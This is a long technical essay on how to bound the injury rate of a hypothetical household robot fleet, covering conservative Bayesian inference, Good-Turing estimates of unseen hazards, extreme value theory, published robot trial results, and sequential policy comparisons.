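Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with this statement. CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the assessor's claim that the rate is at most p (here, one per million hours). When the test produces no failures, this worst prior has two possible rates. It places probability θ on ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but the robot is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

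Bayes' theorem then weighs each rate by how likely it made the observed result. After n hours without a failure,

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

As n grows, (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks much faster than (1 − ε)ⁿ, so confidence in the claim rises. The number of hours needed for 95% confidence is approximately

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. To claim that the cars are at least as safe as humans, a developer that was 90% confident of meeting the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, while one that was only 10% confident would need 476 million. The RAND figure of 275 million is between the two. The same formula gives these results for the robot:

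| Prior confidence in the goal | Injury-free hours needed | 100 test robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 26 years |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 15 years |
| 90% | 750,000 | almost 4 years |
| 95% | none | no test |

The last row shows how much the required testing depends on the prior belief. A company that is already 95% confident needs no test, so a regulator should examine the grounds for that belief at least as carefully as the test.

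Expert judgement alone would not be enough, because an error as large as the one in the 1982 Shuttle estimate would span the gap between the robot's goal and its target. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a separate safety system that uses no machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. For the robot, a force limiter could justify a strong belief only about injuries from the arm's force.

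A strong prior belief also makes failures more damaging to a safety claim. Suppose a driverless car causes one death during testing, and the developer wants to claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With 90% prior confidence, CBI requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1.2 billion for a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all death rates as equally plausible. In the worst prior, the cars that meet the goal are now so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

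CBI never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test. The company has said only that the rate is probably no higher than one per 100 million hours, so the worst prior may put it at exactly that figure. Even a trillion injury-free hours would then give no confidence in a limit of one per 200 million. It is hard to accept that a reasonable person would still have no confidence in that limit after so long a test. Zhao and colleagues reply that an assessor with grounds for a stricter belief can add it, which will change the result. The restriction matters little for the fleet, because its goal is a far lower rate than its target.

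CBI needs little testing when the target is modest. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. With a strong prior belief, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would support a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, while the 3/T rule requires about 3,000. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses CBI to estimate the chance that such robots fail catastrophically.

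The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to estimate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for the average failure rate to calculate confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate gives a result that is too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) works out the worst case for the chance that software will handle its next m demands without failing, which may be closer to what a robot company needs to know when it decides how many robots to release next.

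A company could use such predictions to release robots in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that limits exposure at first and expands it as safe operation improves the conservative prediction. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that starts with no prior knowledge and has 200,000 injury-free hours from its test robots has a one in 15 chance of reaching 3 million without an injury, whether it expands quickly or slowly. If it expands slowly, fewer robots are in homes when the first injury reveals a problem.

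### After an update or a move

Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to a car that gets new software or moves to a new city. The assessor also states a confidence φ that the car is no less safe after the change. They assume the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The last column gives the equivalent figures for the household robot after 750,000 injury-free hours with the old policy.

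| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further robot-hours without an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | 200,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million |

At 99% confidence, the company could test each new policy for a year on 100 robots or for about four days on the full fleet. At 80%, testing on the full fleet would take five weeks, which is too long for a company that updates the policy every month.

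Confidence of 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. Starting from no prior knowledge, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good updates in a row would give 92%, and reaching 99% would take 98, or about eight years of monthly updates. The company would also have to know that each of those updates was no worse, which is what it is trying to find out. Tests before release could raise φ faster, especially if the company repeated every task on which an earlier version had failed.

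A very long safe record can also increase the amount of testing a new version needs. An old version that has run safely over a very long distance is probably excellent, so the new one has more room to be worse. The remaining doubt about the update then becomes the main weakness in the safety claim.

Failure-free operation under different conditions can add little evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car tested in winter and then used in summer in the same city. They are 90% confident that summer is no worse, partly because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 summer scenarios, they raise confidence in the claimed limit from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving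 adds little.

The robot company could make the same comparison between two groups of homes only if it knew which conditions are difficult for its policy. It could count stairs, pets and toddlers, but not difficulties that nobody has recognised. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work.

### When the hours are not alike

All these calculations treat every hour of operation as equivalent. This is valid only if the failure rate is constant, events are independent, and the observed operation is representative of the conditions the robots will later meet.

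If the failure rate were constant, eight weeks of the full fleet would provide as much evidence as 15 years of 100 test robots. But the fleet's eight weeks might include no Christmas and no heatwave, so a hazard involving candles or open windows would be unlikely to appear. The test robots would operate through 15 winters, but in only 100 homes. If one home in 100 has some dangerous feature, there is a 37% chance that none of the test homes has it.

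An average can also hide large differences between homes. Suppose all the injuries happen in the tenth of homes that have toddlers. A fleet that just meets its target of one injury per 500 homes each year would then injure someone in one out of 50 homes with toddlers.

Independence fails when one cause, such as a bad update, affects many robots. If injuries came in batches of ten, 3 million injury-free hours would bound the rate of batches at one per million hours and the rate of injuries at ten per million hours. The fleet would need 30 million injury-free hours, or a year and a half, to support its target. Events within one home are also linked. Salako and Muhammad describe independence between a monitor's successive decisions as "only approximate, at best". A robot may check its camera hundreds of times while handing over one mug, but those checks are closer to one independent test than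 to hundreds.

Representative use is the hardest of these assumptions to check. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure how demanding a site is. The robot's first buyers may be enthusiasts who watch it closely and keep the floor clear for it. If later buyers are frail people who bought it because they cannot clear the floor themselves, the early record will make the robot look safer than it will be for them.

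The company also has to hear about every injury. If families report only one in three, 3 million hours without a report limit the true rate to three injuries per million hours, not one. More detailed logs would help, but Salako and Muhammad show that logging failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be conservative. For example, a monitor that stops the robot's arm can fail by stopping it needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a log that counts both as "failure" does not show how often people were at risk.

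Even a detailed log is sometimes not enough to determine whether a stop was necessary. When the monitor stops the arm and nobody gets hurt, the person might have been unharmed without the stop. Analysts have to reconstruct what the arm would otherwise have done and how the person would have reacted, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

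## Estimating the risk from situations not yet seen

After 100,000 robot-hours without a serious injury, the 3/T rule only bounds the household fleet's rate of serious injuries at 30 per million hours. But the logs from those hours would contain hazardous situations that ended harmlessly, such as a dog's lead caught in the robot's wheels or a hot pan on a wobbly trolley. If most of these situations recur, the robots have probably met most kinds there are, but if nearly every one is new, many more are probably still to come.

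### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that a car can cause when nothing has broken, for instance because its software misreads a scene. It applies only to series-production road vehicles, but its way of sorting scenarios also suits a household robot.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The robot carries tea past a sleeping dog, as in its tests | A hand brushes the mug and the robot lets go |
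| Unknown | A balloon drifts past, which nobody had considered, and the robot copes | Steam clouds the camera, which nobody had considered, and the tea spills |

Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios to try to shrink that group, then change the design to make the known hazardous ones less likely to cause harm. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of each group represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Finding most of the scenarios may therefore leave much of the risk, as with the hazards that expert teams find.

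ISO 21448 requires evidence that the risk from scenarios that remain unknown meets the acceptance criterion "with sufficient confidence". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, worked through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. The developer looks up how far people drive, on average, between rear-end collisions, and requires the system to brake needlessly no more often than that. The developer then calculates the test distance using the reasoning behind the 3/T rule. For highly automated cars, this distance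 is again enormous. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

### Counting the kinds seen once

A method from wartime codebreaking gets more information from the same hours. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that German operators of the Enigma cipher machine chose three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order. The book tended to fall open at the same pages, so operators often picked sequences already used. Alan Turing wanted to estimate the chance that the next sequence was one he had seen before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953. Ecologists had a similar problem with animals they had not yet caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to learn about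 the unseen ones.

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If a given observation had come last in the log, it would have been new only when no other observation in the log was of the same kind. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates the chance that the next observation will be new.

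If a kind of situation has probability p in each hour, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n hours is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the kind is absent for n hours and appears in the next. Summed over all kinds, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ gives the average Good-Turing estimate and p(1 − p)ⁿ gives the average missing mass. These averages differ by at most 1/n.

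Suppose the company's 100 test robots log 100,000 hours, which takes six months, and 40 kinds of hazardous situation appear exactly once. The chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is about 40/100,000, or 4 in 10,000. If one in a hundred of these new situations seriously injures someone, unlisted hazards would cause about 4 serious injuries per million hours, four times the fleet's target. The target leaves only 0.6 injuries per million hours for unlisted hazards, so to meet it, no more than six kinds of hazardous situation could appear exactly once in the test.

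With all 10,000 robots working, a new kind of hazardous situation would at first turn up somewhere every 15 minutes.

### How far off the estimate could be

McAllester and Schapire published a limit in 2000 that holds whatever the distribution of kinds. If G₀ is the Good-Turing estimate and M₀ the true missing mass, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

M₀ ≤ G₀ + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 100,000 hours, the added term is 0.029, so the limit is about 0.03 per hour, or 74 times the estimate. At one injury per hundred novelties, the company could rule out only injury rates above about 300 per million hours. The added term shrinks with the square root of n, so the full fleet would have to work for more than 400 years to reduce it to 0.0001, the novelty rate that corresponds to the target. A later, tighter inequality, which *Calibrated Language Models Must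 Hallucinate* (2023) restates, only halves the limit.

The formula is so loose because its added term is the same whether 40 kinds appeared once or 40,000 did. If the missing mass really were 0.03, the company should have seen about 3,000 kinds exactly once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates the worst-case error of the Good-Turing estimate. At this sample size, that error is typically about 0.0025, six times the estimate, but an error that large requires tens of thousands of kinds seen once or twice.

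A common approximation for the standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If 20 kinds appeared twice, the standard error is about 0.00009 and the 95% upper limit is roughly 0.00055 per hour. This limit is only about 40% above the estimate, and seems a fairer measure of how much chance could affect it.

The approximation breaks down when few kinds appear exactly once. If none do, the estimate is zero, which is no more believable than an injury rate of zero after a short test. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is guaranteed to become accurate in relative terms as the sample grows.

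All of these limits also assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, but hours in the same home are not independent. If a robot passed under the same low-hanging lamp every day, the lamp would appear in the log hundreds of times and would not count as a kind seen once, even if no other test home had one. For a company about to expand from 100 homes to 10,000, it makes more sense to treat each home as one observation. If 80 kinds of hazardous situation each occurred in only one of the 100 test homes, the next home would add 0.8 new kinds on average.

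### Fuzzers and driving data

In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* (2018) treats this like a survey of species, counting each piece of code that an input reaches as one species and each bug as another. Since an unknown bug is a new species, the chance of finding one cannot exceed the chance of finding any new species. Testers can therefore use counts of harmless discoveries to put an upper bound on the risk of a failure that has never happened. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certification companies set a maximum for this residual risk.

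The limit can be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the 100th input reaches a rarely used part of a program. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21 new elements per input. The paper's method instead counts the inputs that contain at least one such element, and gives a 3% chance that an input reaches anything new. In tests on eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A robot's first hour in a home with a newborn could have the same effect, because a cot, a steriliser and a changing mat would all be new at once. If the fleet's 40 kinds had appeared in only 10 separate hours, the chance that an hour brings anything new would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 4 in 10,000.

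A more dangerous error occurs when the fuzzer learns from its discoveries and changes the inputs it generates. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (ESEC/FSE 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk in this case, so a tester who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Similarly, a robot company that retrains its policy after each discovery changes which situations its robots will encounter next.

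Researchers need a catalogue of driving scenarios before they can count how often each one occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, describe recorded drives as sequences of standard actions, such as following another car or cutting in, and then add speeds and distances. They want to use customers' cars to find out how common each scenario is in traffic as a whole, but they consider how best to represent these probabilities an open question.

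A developer with such a catalogue could count the scenarios seen once, but would have to decide whether a vehicle cutting in at 80 km/h is a different scenario from one cutting in at 81 km/h. Every drive could count as new, or none could, depending on how fine the categories are. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to observations that differ by degrees, counting a situation as new if it is far enough from everything seen before. Someone still has to choose how to measure the distance and how far is enough.

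The choice of categories can decide whether the robot passes. By merging the fleet's 40 rare kinds of situation into broader ones that had appeared several times, an analyst could bring the estimate below any limit without making the robots safer. The term "hazardous behavior" also leaves room for such choices. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 uses it frequently, but that neither that standard nor ISO 26262 defines it. The company should at least fix its categories before anyone looks at the logs.

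Categories based on objects would also miss new combinations. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then drive on once the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both situations.

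### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory works with a measurement instead of categories. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest recorded level. Traffic researchers apply it to near misses, measuring, for example, how many seconds separated two cars from a collision. For the household robot, the company could record how hard the arm presses on people.

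The method uses only the readings above some high threshold u. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that such a reading exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the force has a maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and very large forces quickly become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and they remain much more common.

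Suppose the arm presses on someone with more than 50 newtons once per 1,000 hours, σ is 10 newtons, and serious injuries begin at 150 newtons.

| Shape ξ | Serious injuries per million hours |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0, because the force never exceeds 100 newtons |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 |

In 100,000 hours the company would collect about 100 readings above the threshold, enough to estimate ξ to within about 0.2. If the best estimate of ξ were zero, the data would be compatible with every row of the table, and so with both a very safe robot and one that misses its target by a factor of four. More data would narrow the range, but the extrapolation also assumes that hard contacts have the same causes as light ones. If the arm presses too hard only when a sensor fails, readings taken while the sensor worked can't be used to estimate how often that will happen.

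Some evidence suggests that driving behaviour has heavy tails. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a power law with one or two parameters describes the randomness in both human and automated driving, especially in the tail. The paper attributes the unrealistic collision rates in many simulations to inadequate modelling of long tails. Its result concerns how far drivers deviate from typical behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence that there are very many rare kinds of hazard.

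### When repair works

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that simply driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it could fail as a strategy if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, as in his example of car B. But car B's kinds of surprise were all equally rare, whereas in a home some are probably much more common than others.

Consider two robots that each start with 1,000 hazardous surprises per million hours. The short-tail robot has 20 kinds of surprise, and each occurs 50 times per million hours. The long-tail robot has 22,222 kinds:

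| Number of kinds | Occurrences of each per million hours | Total per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 200 |

If engineers permanently fix each kind the first time it appears, the expected rates fall as follows:

| Robot-hours so far | Short-tail robot, surprises per million hours | Long-tail robot, surprises per million hours |
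|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 652 |
| 1 million | under 1 | 453 |
| 10 million | under 1 | 255 |
| 100 million | under 1 | 74 |

Repair works almost immediately for the short-tail robot. For the long-tail robot, each tenfold increase in experience removes only about 200 more surprises per million hours. The 100 test robots would need five years to reach a million hours, and the surprise rate would still be almost half its initial value, so Koopman is right about testing before launch. The full fleet would reach 100 million hours in the same time and reduce the rate by 93%, but it would encounter almost 15,000 surprises in people's homes along the way. If one in a hundred caused a serious injury, there would be about 150 serious injuries, compared with the 100 that the target allows over five years.

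The company could tell early which robot it has by making no repairs during the first 100,000 hours and counting the kinds of surprise that appeared exactly once. Either robot would log about 100 surprises in that time, but the short-tail robot would probably have at most one such kind, while the long-tail robot would have about 65.

Koopman was cautious about which case applies to roads, and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides for *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He has since become more confident that the tail is heavy, and estimates that robotaxis are easily a decade away from handling enough rare situations by themselves, if they ever can. He also doubts that retraining always fixes a fault. He suspects that engineers may struggle to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior when one network handles everything from camera images to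 steering. If half of all repairs failed, even the short-tail robot would have about 500 surprises per million hours.

But the table may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that each repair fixes only one kind. A lidded cup prevents spills from many causes, and a policy that learns to avoid a dog's lead may also avoid a phone charger's cable. Koopman also expected that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations would help. To know how much it helps, the company would have to test how well its policy generalises.

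### Change and severity

Both the Good-Turing estimate and the repair table assume that the world stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, includes software updates and changes in the surroundings among the reasons why earlier driving experience may no longer count. An update is less of a problem if the company defines its kinds of situation by what is in the room, because new software does not affect how many homes have a dog asleep in front of the armchair. But it may change how the robot behaves near the dog, in which case the old log would still show how often the situation occurs but not how dangerous it is. New products, seasons and customers do affect the frequencies.

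The severity of unseen situations is harder to estimate than their frequency. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about one in 292 million, so a million tickets would probably not include a winner, and anyone who learned the payouts from those tickets would miss the largest. Similarly, 40 harmless new situations don't show how severe the next one could be.

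The figure of one injury per hundred novelties was invented. If none of the 40 situations seen once hurt anyone, the share of novelties that cause a serious injury could still be as high as 7.2%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the novelty rate of 4 in 10,000 gives 29 injuries per million hours, close to the 30 that the 3/T rule gives for 100,000 injury-free hours. The two results agree because both rest on the same absence of injuries. The Good-Turing estimate therefore gives a tighter upper limit on harm only if the company has other evidence about severity, such as a physical limit on the arm's force or on how much hot liquid the robot can carry.

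## Physical trials of learned robot policies

Laboratories usually measure how reliable a learned policy is by having a robot attempt a task many times and counting the successes. The best results of 2026 are close to perfect on a single chore, but in other tests robots failed about half the time or more.

### Success rates in 2026

Sunday, a company developing a household robot, had its robot fold clothes in homes it had not seen in training. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). The company set the scope and grading rules beforehand, had a second annotator review every grade, and published the videos. The test was unusually careful, but it covered only one chore, and the company graded its own results. Another company, Generalist, had claimed 99% reliability for its GEN-1 model in April, according to Ars Technica's *From folding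 boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026).

Robots succeed less often at longer chores. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested one in 30 unfamiliar homes, asking it to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that it completed 56% of the trials, counting only fully completed chores. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has yet peer-reviewed the company's figures. Long chores are harder partly because every step has to succeed. If each step works 95% of the time, a ten-step chore works only about 60% of the time.

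New tasks are even harder. LiberAI (2026) tested its robot ten times on each of 60 tasks for which it had no robot demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 36% of trials overall, with 63.5% success on tasks that only involved picking something up and putting it down and 10.5% on the hardest group.

Few tests are run independently of the model's developer. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available VLAs on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same robot remotely. *The VLA Reality Check*, a talk about the same benchmark, reports an average of about four minutes between human assists in April 2026. A household robot that needed help this often would interrupt its owner about 80 times a day. Arkhangelskiy used each model's default training recipe, so careful tuning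 might have improved the results.

Figures from workplaces are harder to interpret. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry where a robot running the π0.6 model worked autonomously 92% of the time. In an eight-hour shift, the remaining 8% is about 38 minutes, which could be one long intervention or a hundred short ones. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence, the model's developer, welcomes "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people still intervene. Some of their interventions may have prevented damage or injury, but a success rate does not measure how many.

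Published results also don't always hold up when others repeat the tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reran published models in simulation. One had an official score of 95 out of 100 at handing over a block but scored 5 in the rerun, though it matched its official scores on other tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concludes from its review that most demonstrations show robots tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and that nobody should assume a skill transfers unless the developer has shown it.

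### What the trials count

In *Think Only When Needed* (2026), a robot arm had to place a white object upright in a tray, and a person recorded a success once the object had stayed upright for two seconds. An arm that knocked a glass off the table on the way would still have passed. Graders at the company Sunday deducted points if the edges of a shirt were more than two inches out of line, but the company gives no figures for injuries, damage or hard contact with people.

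Arkhangelskiy comes closer to measuring safety by counting "hard failures", from which the robot cannot recover. These include items lost outside the work area, items left on the table at the end, and safety stops. But a dropped spoon counts the same as an arm that had to be stopped before it hit something.

Few tests measure damage directly. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulated test in which nine language models controlled a humanoid robot by writing code. In a separate experiment, the testers included a breakable dish and told the models it was fragile. Seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

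A failed task often hurts nobody, and a successful one can hurt somebody. In the physical trials of *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), one policy often froze when a cube started in a position that the training data barely covered. That is harmless with a cube, though not with a pan of boiling water. Conversely, a robot may fold every towel correctly and then leave the basket at the top of the stairs. If a robot attempts r tasks an hour,

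injuries per hour = r × [P(failure) × P(injury | failure) + P(success) × P(injury | success)].

The trials estimate P(failure) but provide almost no information about the two injury probabilities. If each robot in the household fleet attempted 20 tasks an hour and failed as rarely as Sunday's robot, it would fail about once in a working day, and the fleet would fail about 3.6 million times a year. Even if successful tasks never caused serious injuries, no more than one failure in 180,000 could cause one if the fleet were to stay within its target of 20 a year.

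To link failures to injuries, testers would have to record what happens between them. For a hot drink, they could measure how often the robot spills it, how often someone is within reach of the spill, and how hot the liquid is when it lands. They could replace the person with an instrumented dummy and cause the same spill hundreds of times. This would give the company evidence about severity, which it cannot get from counting folded shirts, but only for the ways of getting hurt that someone had thought to measure.

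### What the trials bound

If a policy succeeds n times in a row, the 95% upper limit p on its failure rate per task satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, by the same reasoning as the 3/T rule. Failures raise the limit, as the two dropped mugs did.

| Attempts | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (Sunday's sleeveless tops) | 0 | 35% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 785 (all of Sunday's attempts) | 7 | 1.7% |
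| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 60 million | 0 | 5 in 100 million |

Sunday reports a 100% success rate for folding both shorts and sleeveless tops, but the robot folded only seven sleeveless tops. Ten attempts per task is common, for example in LiberAI's tests and in *Beyond Data Scaling*. Even more thorough studies have few trials per condition. *H-VLA* (2026) reports 228 physical trials for each of three models, but these cover three tasks in three kinds of setting, so each model has only 18 to 30 trials per combination. Even if all 18 trials succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 15%.

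The last row is the fleet's target of one serious injury per million hours. At 20 tasks an hour, that is 5 per 100 million tasks, and showing it takes 60 million tasks without an injury. Sunday would have to repeat its entire test about 76,000 times to reach that total. Its 785 attempts took about 30 hours of folding, so even if nobody was hurt, they would show only that the injury rate is below 100,000 per million hours.

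Factory work provides more operating hours, but under different conditions. Market Business News reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours. If no one was injured, that record would support an upper limit of 2,400 injuries per million hours. BMW had also added safety barriers and partitions, but households will not have partitions between robots and young children.

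Attempts in the same home are not independent, so counting homes is again safer than counting attempts. Sunday does not report how many homes there were. If Figure's robot injured nobody in the 30 homes it visited, it could still injure someone in up to 9.5% of homes during a similar visit.

### Comparing two policies

A company often needs to know only whether its new policy is better than the old one. *Think Only When Needed* compared π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, with the same model plus a component that can reword its instructions. The original succeeded in 79 of 150 trials and the modified version in 118 of 150. If the two were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a million.

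Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a gap of five percentage points from success counts would take 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials per object. The 13 recent papers he surveyed typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and never gave a confidence interval. Many published claims that one policy beats another may therefore be due to chance.

Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by recording how long the robot takes to finish, counting a hard failure as an infinite time. For each policy, he plots the share of operations finished by time t, then measures the largest vertical gap between two policies' curves. With 25 to 30 runs per object, this comparison detected differences that success counts missed, but it could not separate the best two models.

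An ordinary statistical test produces too many false positives if testing continues until the answer looks clear. Someone who checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, will wrongly find a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow repeated checking of results. A simple one works like a series of bets. Testers run the old and new policies in pairs and ignore every pair in which both succeed or both fail. They start with one unit of imaginary money and always bet half of what they have on the new policy. Their money grows by half if only the new policy succeeds and halves if only the old one does. They can check their total after every pair and declare the new policy better once they have 20 units. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance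 of ever reaching 20 units and wrongly declaring it better is at most 5%.

Eight decisive pairs in a row would be enough. For a gap as large as the one between 79 and 118 successes, this test would need roughly 40 to 45 pairs on average instead of 150. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a more refined test, STEP, which needs close to the smallest possible number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures other than success and failure. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies and lets testers stop at any time. It assigns more trials to the policies that are hardest to tell apart, and testers can use simulated results to decide where to begin. If the simulator is wrong, they waste some trials, but the error guarantee still holds.

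The household robot company could use such tests to catch an update that makes the robot worse at its tasks. Conservative Bayesian inference requires confidence that the new version is no less safe, and the tests would give the company some grounds for that confidence. But no affordable comparison would distinguish a policy that causes one serious injury per million hours from one that causes two.

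### Bounds for new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, bound how well a policy will do on average in environments it has never entered. The developer collects N example environments at random. Before looking at them, the developer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, and training then turns this into a new distribution P, from which the robot draws its policy. If each run has a cost between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

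average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the examples + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The term KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. This term loosens the bound, but it allows the same environments to be used both to train the policy and to bound its cost, which would normally require a separate set of test environments. Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a small drone that flew between real obstacles.

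For the household fleet, the cost is 1 if the robot seriously injures someone in a home within a year and 0 otherwise, so the target is about 0.002, or one home in 500. If there were no injuries and training had not moved the distribution, the limit at 95% confidence would be 0.17 with 100 homes and 0.02 with 10,000 homes, which is still ten times the target. A tighter version of the bound would reach the target with about 4,000 injury-free homes, compared with 1,500 under the 3/T rule.

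Real training moves the distribution, so the actual limits would be worse. For a network with billions of parameters, the divergence can easily exceed the number of homes, pushing the limit above 1 and making it useless. A company with enough homes would do better to keep some out of training and apply the simpler binomial limit to those.

Both approaches assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the examples. Researchers can make this true for obstacle courses by generating all of them with one random procedure. But a robot company can't draw next year's customers at random. If its example homes belong to volunteers with tidy flats, the bound applies only to similar homes.

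### Moving away from the training data

Several experiments tested policies in conditions that differed from those in training. Sunday trained one version of its policy without the large general dataset it normally uses first. This version succeeded in 96% of attempts in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. *The VLA Reality Check* reports that blocking the external camera reduced one model's performance by 22 percentage points and another's by only 6. The wording of a request can matter as much as the surroundings. A researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* recalls an early experiment with an air fryer that succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after half an hour of improving the instructions.

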